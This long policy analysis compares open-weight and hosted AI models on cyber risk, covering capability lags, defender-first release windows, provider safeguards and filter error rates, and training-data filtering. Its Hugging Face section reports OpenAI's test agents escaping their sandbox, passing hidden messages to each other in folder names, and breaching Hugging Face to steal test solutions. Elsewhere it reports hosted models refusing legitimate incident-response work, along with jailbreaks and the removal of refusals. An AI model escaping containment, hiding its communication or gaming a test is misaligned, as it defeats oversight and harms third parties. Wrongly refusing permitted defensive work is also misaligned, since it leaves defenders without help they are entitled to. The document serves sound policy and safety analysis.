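| Raschka, December | General tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
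| UK AISI, December | Attacks on three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The researchers disagree partly because they stop counting at different points. UK AISI compares release dates. Epoch AI counted up to October, although Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 in August, about five months after GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's result would fall inside the July range if it were counted UK AISI's way. Raschka gives both kinds of figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and they differ by a month for the same score.

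The choice of task matters more. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out in July 2026. That month UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given flaw into a complete working attack (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A developer that looked only at the general index would have thought Kimi K3 was much closer to matching those models at cyberattacks than it was.

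Open models can lag less in hacking than they do overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a model from December 2025 but similar in hacking to one from February 2026. Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 on hacking exercises. In Z.ai's own tests, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* summarises, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 narrowly beat it on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws. A single figure for "the cyber lag" can therefore hide the fact that a model is level with the frontier at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them.

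Benchmarks also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. None of the figures shows the gap closing steadily. Raschka's lags at release were 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and, less than a month later, 175 for Ergo.

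### Why a lag is not a waiting time

These lags describe pairs of models, whereas λS and λD describe groups of people. Even if the lag is five months, a hostile intelligence service might not have to wait that long. It could steal the closed model in the first week or buy hosted access under a false name. It might also need only a much weaker model for its task, and so have had an adequate substitute before the closed model came out.

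Other actors wait longer than the lag. Few small defenders or small-scale criminals can run a model as large as Kimi K3 unless somebody hosts it for them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips catch up with the frontier within a year. Defenders who have a model they can run must still connect it to their systems and learn to use it. Commey extends the model to include a separate delay between the publication of the weights and each group's effective use of them.

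The starting date is uncertain too. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that tests a model internally for three months before launch has a longer lead over open models than this count shows, and so does anyone who steals the model during those months.

Most importantly, Commey's result depends on the difference between two groups, while a lag is one number for everyone. Model benchmarks can't show whether λS is greater than λD, because that depends on facts about people, such as how often thieves and resellers succeed and how long a small security team takes to get approval for a new tool.

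The lags still give a rough idea of scale. If foreign releases were the only route and the wait averaged five months, the rate would be 2.4 per year for anyone able to run the model, more than twice Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries. After a year, release would add only 0.09q for each group. By then, most of the protection from withholding would be gone, along with most of the disadvantage to defenders.

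Some commentators take this as a reason to drop the argument. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) agrees with the Five Eyes security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking models away from malicious actors. UK AISI, working from similar evidence, describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Five months could be enough to repair many of the flaws that a new model finds.

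### The race inside a defender-first window

In a defender-first window, the developer tries to use that time by giving the model to selected defenders while everybody else waits. The defenders gain a head start only if they put a protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes.

Commey treats this as a race. Defenders deploy a protection at rate μ, so they take 1/μ years on average. Adversaries find a substitute at rate λS, and the developer publishes the weights after τ years. The likelihood of deployment at any moment t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window, from 0 to τ, gives the chance that defenders finish in time:

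μ/(μ + λS) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

With μ at 2.5, defenders need a little under five months on average. If λS is 0.95 and the window lasts six months, they finish in time about 60% of the time. Extending the window to a year raises this to 70%, but no extension could raise it above 72%, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. Doubling the defenders' speed while keeping the six-month window raises it to 80%, so in this example help with deployment improves their chances more than a longer window does.

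Slow defenders gain very little from a window when adversaries are quick. Defenders need two years on average when μ is 0.5, and adversaries need three months when λS is 4. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one would do no better. Commey concludes that a window's length is poor evidence of a head start.

The formula describes one representative deployment by a defender who has the model. It leaves out fixes that do not work, copies that leak from the selected defenders, and defenders the developer did not select. A window that works well for 50 large companies may do nothing for a small water utility, unless those companies repair the software the utility uses.

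### Two real windows

Anthropic opened the best-known window, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that about 50 partners received exclusive early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in widely used software on its own. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that the program later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The program uncovered more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first month or so.

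Withholding Mythos Preview delayed holders of open weights by no more than about six months, if GLM-5.3 counts as an adequate substitute. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reported on 2 October that Anthropic itself had found the two models close in ability and GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass. Epoch AI's hacking index also scores them similarly, with 165 for Mythos Preview and 160 for GLM-5.3. Adversaries with other routes to similar capabilities may have waited less.

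Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for a much shorter time when it launched the model in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company delayed publishing them for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. During the delay, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and announced that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

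Two weeks is a very short head start. Commey's baseline rates give a 9% chance that a defender would deploy a protection in that time. Even if no adversary could find a substitute, defenders would need to take only about 20 days on average to have an even chance of deploying within two weeks. Software companies normally allow much longer. By a longstanding convention, which Anthropic follows, the finder of a flaw keeps it private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. If a partner found a flaw on the first day of Z.ai's window and followed this convention, the flaw could still be unrepaired when the weights came out.

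Z.ai had other reasons for its choice. According to Baptista and Chen's report for Reuters, it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Releasing the model after two weeks of testing serves that aim better than giving large organisations exclusive access for six months, but it also gives opportunistic attackers the model on the same day as the smaller teams.

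### How many fixes reached users

Both companies advertised the number of flaws found, but a flaw stays open to attack until someone fixes it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, so outsiders can follow part of Glasswing's progress. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 projects, who had fixed 97 of the reported flaws.

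Anthropic then added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes in about two months. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings and 217 fixes as of 2 November.

That is far slower than Commey's baseline, in which defenders deploy fixes at a rate of 2.5 per year and would fix about a third of their outstanding flaws in two months. Maintainers already had roughly 2,100 reported flaws in September, and 15 fixes is less than 1% of those.

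However, the ledger undercounts what Glasswing achieved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, disputes part of the reading by VulnCheck, a security company that sells information about software flaws. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits anything that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products. Those companies probably repair flaws at a higher rate because they can assign paid engineers to the work. Anthropic also did not update the ledger from late May to early September, so some repairs may be missing or recorded late. The 217 fixes are best read as a minimum, and as evidence about volunteers and small projects more than about large companies.

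Nobody outside the program can say how far the true number is above the minimum. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, written after the May update, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, the window was even weaker, since adversaries would have had adequate substitutes for that task from the start.

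Open-source projects are short of people to check and repair flaws. Anthropic's May update, quoted by longform.social, says that several maintainers lacked capacity and that some asked the company to slow down so they had time to write fixes. Some reports also waste maintainers' time. VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates in the November ledger, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Finding more flaws adds to this queue, so giving defenders a better model can leave the rate at which they deploy fixes unchanged or even reduce it.

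GitHub and Microsoft tried doing more of the checking before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. In July 2026 the White House announced a larger scheme, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle meant to verify AI-assisted findings, rank them and pass them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures for how quickly the flaws are fixed.

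A fix protects users only after they install it, and Anthropic's ledger does not count installations. This delay matters more once capable open models are available, because attackers can use them to study a published fix and find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox from fixes that its developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

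## How a hosted provider refuses misuse, and whom it refuses by mistake

A company that runs a model on its own servers has several chances to act against misuse. If a criminal wants the model's help stealing a retailer's customer database, the company can turn him away at sign-up, block a request, recognize the attack from his requests taken together, or act after the theft.

### From sign-up to withdrawal

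At sign-up, the provider can examine only the customer, who has not yet made a request. An identity check can exclude people the provider has banned before, and it ties later requests to a name or a payment card. It reveals little about what a new customer intends, and a criminal can avoid it by using somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a trade in stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paying customer's account. Thieves collect the keys from public code, mobile apps and websites, and sell them to resellers who offer cheap access to AI models.

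The model's trained refusal is the first safeguard that responds to the criminal's request. If he asks outright for help robbing a retailer, the model will probably decline. But it cannot check his story, and he can change his request slightly. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-run propaganda operation asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

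A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks both requests and answers and can block either. It can stop a harmful answer even after a false story has led the main model to write it. The provider can also change the filter without retraining the main model. When a filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocks a request about hacking, the service notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model.

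If the filter judges one exchange at a time, the criminal can split the break-in into steps that look harmless. Scanning a network, testing a password and sorting a database are all routine work for a security team. Monitoring across requests can reveal a sequence, speed or list of targets that would be unlikely from an honest customer. The provider can then ban the account, which stops even requests that would have passed every other check, at least until the criminal finds another account.

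Banning a criminal's account does not help a retailer whose database the criminal has already copied. The provider may be the only outsider who knows about the theft. If it warns the retailer, the retailer can change its passwords and look for the intruder. The provider can also report the theft to the authorities, which can lead to an investigation.

A provider can also use what it learns from one attacker to protect against others. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from finding. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new filter that applies to every user of the service and blocks this technique more than 99% of the time.

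Withdrawing the model stops misuse that the provider does not yet know how to block. After learning of Amazon's report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality at once, so it suspended both models for everybody. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after honest customers had gone 19 days without it. The suspension may have hindered attackers very little, because several less capable models found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, although the company had an obvious interest in that result.

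### What Anthropic caught, and when

The best-documented case of monitoring catching misuse that trained refusal missed is from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, none of which was shown the whole attack. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

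The sustained activity eventually exposed the group. At the peak of this activity, Claude was handling several operations per second, too many for a human team to direct one by one. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Claude had also accidentally hindered the group by sometimes producing made-up results or passwords that did not work.

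Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four hacking cases from the report alongside the earlier one.

| Who used Claude | Purpose | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group (2025) | Espionage | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Group linked to Russian state espionage | Espionage, mainly against Ukraine | More than 20 targets, email taken from at least 8 organisations |
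| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | Espionage and finding new software flaws | About 50 targets, at least 3 breached |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Data theft and extortion | One breach exposed about 200 client organisations |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Exposing people linked to a political movement | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |

In every row, the provider acted after some of the damage had been done. Stolen keys made detection harder. The hacktivist used only other people's API keys for a month and rotated them, so his requests blended in with those of the real customers. One stolen key gave a ShinyHunters affiliate access for about three weeks. An identity check doesn't help in such cases, and monitoring has to distinguish between two people using the same account.

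Hosted access stopped some attackers completely. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen approaches, and Anthropic says all of them failed.

The company also had more success when it could act before an operation reached the public. It found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little response from real readers. A social media company usually discovers such a campaign once the posts are circulating, whereas an AI provider may see the preparation. The provider may still need outside help, as Anthropic did when it found the operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

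All of this is Anthropic's account of its own work. Anthropic chose the cases, which it calls its most notable and novel, and it cannot count attackers it never noticed. It gives no figure for the share of misuse it stops. Outsiders can check some details. For example, Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on how the Russian group infected guests' devices through hotel wifi. Anthropic's reports are therefore good evidence that hosted models have helped serious attackers, but not of how well the safeguards work overall.

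Anthropic found no hacking misuse of Fable or Mythos models, and says that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harm. The lack of detected misuse is limited evidence for that claim, because the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months, and a provider whose monitoring had failed would also have found nothing.

### Does being watched deter attackers?

Safeguards could also prevent attacks that never appear in any report, by deterring attackers. Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hosted models carry a hidden risk for attackers, because even someone who opens a fake account and tricks the model into helping leaves a record on the provider's servers. If the provider later discovers the attacker, defenders can learn his methods, goals and targets. Saxe thought this risk had helped keep attackers from making full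 use of AI agents.

Saxe wrote shortly after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. He considered it the first open-weight model that many people thought capable of long, independent tasks. An attacker could run it privately on eight high-end chips, train it to accept any request, and leave no record with a provider. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. He concluded that governments should worry less about keeping the best models from attackers and more about getting those models to defenders quickly.

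Anthropic's cases show that attackers reveal information about themselves when they use a hosted model. Its investigators learned that two members of the Changsha group were undergraduates, and that one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. They also learned which drone makers the Russian group had stolen from and which designs it was studying. Anthropic published technical traces of several operations, which other defenders can use to recognise them.

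These attackers used Claude anyway, including two espionage groups with strong reasons for secrecy. They may have underestimated the monitoring or considered the model worth the risk. Exposure matters even less to extortionists and hacktivists, who publish what they steal. Stolen keys further reduce the risk of exposure because the records then point to the wrong customer, although they still contain the attacker's targets and methods.

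None of this refutes Saxe, since people deterred by the monitoring would not appear among the cases, and most of the cases began before any open model was as capable as GLM-5.2. If he is right, careful attackers will now leave hosted services, but a provider's reports are a poor test of that. If hacking cases on Claude fell by half next year, Anthropic could not easily tell whether its safeguards had worked or the attackers had moved to their own machines.

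Saxe probably overstates how much deterrence there was to lose. The loss of warnings to victims is easier to establish. When an attacker uses a hosted model, the provider can sometimes warn the victims, as Anthropic did in 2025, but nobody can give that warning if the attacker runs a model privately.

### The arithmetic of wrongful refusal

A provider that catches more misuse usually also refuses more honest people. Suppose it receives 1,000,000 requests about security, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocks 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

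The filter sounds accurate, but legitimate requests are so much more common that a small error rate produces many errors. If m is the share of requests that are malicious, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, then the share of blocked requests that are really malicious is:

ms / (ms + (1 − m)f)

Here, 4.5% of the requests the filter blocks are malicious. If a tenth of all requests were malicious, about 84% of those blocked by the same filter would be malicious.

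Providers can make a filter more or less strict. The next table uses the same million requests with three invented settings.

| Setting | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 900 | 100 | 4,995 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 2% | 950 | 50 | 19,980 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |

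Moving from the loosest setting to the middle one blocks about 300 more legitimate requests for each extra malicious request it stops. Moving from the middle to the strictest blocks about 750. The strictest setting is worthwhile only if a malicious request does at least 750 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That could easily be true of an attack on a hospital, but it is unlikely if the attacker can quickly get the same help from another model.

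Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this band a "safety margin", and the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. The filter that Anthropic added after Amazon's report also blocks more routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do what Amazon's technique had unlocked, those extra refusals added little security.

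The overall error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. Suppose 2,000 of the legitimate requests come from teams investigating break-ins, and the filter blocks 80% of them. Those 1,600 refusals are only 8% of all wrongful refusals, so the overall rate can stay at 2% while the filtered model is almost useless to the investigators. They are especially likely to be wrongly refused because their evidence consists of real attack commands.

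According to longform.social, Anthropic said that Fable 5 passed requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Rob T. Lee, then chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found in early tests that it did so for routine incident-response work. Most sessions have nothing to do with security, so the overall rate is a poor measure of how often defenders are refused.

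### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face started a public argument about this problem. The break-in began inside OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' trained refusals and switched off the filters it uses for customers, to measure the most the models could do (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

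The agents worked in a sealed environment with no direct internet connection. They could install software only through a program called Artifactory, which fetched packages for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet on 8 July. They also left messages for one another in its folder names, so one agent could pass on a password or technique it had found.

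Some agents then worked out that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, and set up a base on a program that a customer of another company, Modal, had left poorly protected. From there they uploaded datasets designed to attack the computers that processed them. One dataset made those computers return their own files, including passwords, and another made them run the agents' commands.

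Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between early on 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most failed, but the agents ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level control of a connected group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained five datasets that appeared to contain test solutions. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models it hosts for the public.

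Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that several security systems had produced warnings, but nobody had connected them soon enough. After cutting off the intruding agents, the team had to work out which passwords they had taken and which of the many traces mattered.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the hosted models that the team tried first blocked its requests because their filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work". This was probably a mistake by Anthropic's own rules, because its published categories for Fable 5 list log analysis, incident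 response and taking malware apart as harmless uses that its filters should allow.

The team then ran its own compressed copy of GLM-5.2, which helped decode commands that the agents had scrambled and split into pieces. The decoding mattered because a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test on 20 July, after a separate alarm led its staff to stolen Hugging Face passwords. It had missed earlier chances, including on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The safeguards that a provider builds for its customers did not protect anyone here, because OpenAI was running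 the models itself and had turned those safeguards off.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who supports open models, soon said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that a team in the middle of an incident cannot have its tools refusing to examine evidence or its account flagged. Delangue has a commercial interest in the question because his company's business is built around open models.

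The incident supports the narrower claim that, at least once, an open-weight model let defenders do urgent work that the hosted models they tried had largely refused. Hugging Face did not publish how many requests it made or what share the models refused. It also did not run the same records through both kinds of model under the same conditions, so nobody can say how long the refusals delayed the work or whether an unblocked Claude would have done better. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Sacks's conclusion also leaves out attackers, who benefit too when a model handles every request, and GLM-5.2's safeguards are weak.

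### Getting defenders past the filter

Providers have developed verified access further than any other remedy. A provider checks defenders' identities in advance, then applies looser filters to their accounts. It no longer has to judge from the text alone whether a request comes from a criminal. In the example of a million requests, suppose verified defenders send 300,000 of the legitimate ones and their wrongful refusal rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. Total wrongful refusals then fall by 5,400, to 14,580, without loosening the filter for anyone else.

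OpenAI already had such a scheme before the break-in and had expanded it in May, as its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes. Hugging Face joined only after the break-in. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had expanded from one level of access to three by October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the entry level, Defense Access. The other two levels are for organisations and by default cover at most 75 and 25 approved users. Every level forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused even when their work is allowed.

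Verified accounts pass through a looser filter, which makes them useful to defenders and valuable to thieves. A criminal who steals a verified key can get answers to requests that the provider would refuse from an ordinary account. Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes and the companies that test AI. Providers can reduce the danger by tying a key to particular machines and watching its use closely, but a small company may find these conditions hard to meet.

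Verification also takes time. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, an article by the technology vendor WWT, says some applicants received approval within a business day. The agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face between a Saturday and a Monday. A company that applies after discovering an intruder could wait through the whole attack.

Emergency access would be for those companies. After the break-in, Diana Kelley of Noma Security complained that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way past the filters, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Verified access did exist by then, so her complaint best fits victims that had not enrolled. Emergency access would require staff on duty at weekends and a way to confirm the victim's identity, perhaps through a national cybersecurity agency. The provider could then loosen the filters for a few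 days.

An attacker would have good reason to pose as a desperate victim, as the Chinese group posed as security testers. The provider could limit that risk by allowing emergency users to analyse records but not to run commands on a network. A malicious user would then gain less, though he could still learn how to improve his malware.

Emergency access would also require the victim to send its evidence, possibly including live passwords, to an outside company. Hugging Face did not know until 20 July that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack, so before then it might have sent its evidence to OpenAI.

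Defenders can avoid both the refusal and the disclosure by running a fallback model themselves. Hugging Face advises them to choose a capable one and test it before an incident. Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, agrees that defenders need a tested model and says an exception process does not count as a fallback. He helped write a post-mortem that recommends this, and says readers should discount his enthusiasm for that reason.

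The defender also has to trust everything that runs alongside the model. CTech points out that this includes the operating system and supporting software, which somebody must maintain between incidents. Keeping the fallback on separate machines would be sensible, since an intruder who controls a company's network may control its emergency tools too. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. It had engineers who run AI models for a living, but most hospitals and water companies do not. For them, relying on a security firm or public agency that keeps a tested model ready for many clients is more realistic than keeping a private copy.

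A company that can enrol in verified access in advance should do so, because it provides the strongest models for everyday work. The company also needs a fallback if its evidence cannot be shared with outsiders or if a refusal during an attack would be harmful. Emergency access would mainly help victims who had arranged neither verified access nor a fallback.

The case for a fallback depends on a good open-weight model being available, but it does not require developers to publish their newest models. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking when Hugging Face used it, but it was good enough to read the logs.

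## What limits misuse after the weights are public

An attacker can download the same GLM-5.2 weights that Hugging Face's investigators used. Z.ai cannot refuse either of them, but the attacker may still face obstacles. The model may refuse a request or lack the information needed to carry it out. Its licence may forbid the use, a website or cloud company may refuse to serve the attacker, and the hardware may cost too much.

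### Trained refusals

A developer decides how firmly its model refuses on the day of release. After that, each holder controls the refusals in their own copy.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's trained refusals by running the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers, without extra filters. It sent the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and publicly known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) made little difference. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, without describing the purpose as malicious, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them.

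GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. Some of that gap is probably due to the American companies' own filters, which CAISI left switched on. People who hold GLM-5.2's weights have no such filter unless they add one.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

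Z.ai strengthened GLM-5.3's safeguards and published its weights. About a month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government's findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with theirs.

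All these tests left the trained refusals in place, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points to thousands of published text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards. A novice can download one of these without knowing how to make it. Altered image models have already become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

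Researchers have tried to train refusals that survive tampering. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says people can undo current versions of this training within minutes. Casper and colleagues think such training can at best make the refusals more laborious to remove. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model for its own business.

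Trained refusals still stop people who use the published weights unchanged and ask openly for something harmful. They can get around this by rewording the request or finding a copy altered to remove the refusals.

### Knowledge the model never learned

A model that refuses to explain how to make a virus more infectious may still contain the answer in its weights. Refusal training suppresses that knowledge only shallowly, so someone who holds the weights can recover it by removing the refusals. If the developer instead leaves the relevant material out of training, there is no knowledge to recover, and the holder must teach the model the subject, which takes suitable material as well as computing power.

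In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI (a research group that builds open models), UK AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered text and the others from filtered text.

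The filter first searched documents for keywords taken from biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to be flagged. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final phase. In a gentler version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the loss from that phase to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

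The researchers measured the result with questions about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, which stand in for more dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they had the models assess each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second test, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer.

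The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, which earlier researchers had consistently undone within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly broke the best of those added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing biology knowledge.

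Each attempt of ten thousand training steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could continue for longer at little cost. They expect the attacker to have more trouble finding the right training material. Their own came from a research collection that, together with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering should therefore work best against novices, who cannot write the missing material themselves, and an expert who could write it has less need of the model. But if one expert retrained a model and published it, the protection would end for everybody.

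The filtered models could also use dangerous information when somebody supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models answered them well when given a passage containing each answer. A safeguard added after training made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the defences worked against an attacker who both supplied the passage and retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, the attacker could read it without a model. This is a fair point about a single fact, but less so about a stack of papers that a novice needs a capable model to explain.

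Their experiment used small models without chat training and measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Other attempts have had mixed results. A review by Casper and colleagues cites research that found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Filtering out toxic text does not reliably make a model resist producing it, perhaps because rudeness, unlike virology, takes little specialised knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work against hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

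### The trimmed Kimi model

Developers can partly limit misuse by making a model less capable of hacking. In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced that it had deliberately done this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reports that removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

K3.1 Pro's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still finished 48 points ahead of Kimi K3, instead of 57.5. Moonshot therefore published a model that kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

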